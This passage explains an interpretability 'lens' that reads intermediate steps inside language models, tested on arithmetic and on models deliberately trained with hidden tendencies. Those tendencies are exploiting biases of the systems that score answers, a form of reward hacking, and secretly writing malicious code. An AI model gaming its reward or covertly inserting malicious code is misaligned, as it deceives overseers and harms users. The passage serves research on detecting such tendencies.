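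As with the microprocessor, researchers can check the methods used on language models by trying them on cases where they already know the answer. Arithmetic is close to such a case, because the written problem sets out the steps and their order, though a model might use another method. Opus 4.5 correctly gave 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, which matches those steps. Patching confirmed that each number affected the result at about the depth where it appeared.

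Researchers can also train a hidden tendency into a model and then look for it. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Nanda was impressed by the first result but unsure whether it would extend to ordinary models. Such training can make a model represent its narrow subject almost all the time, so a deliberately trained tendency may be much easier to find than one that arose by itself.
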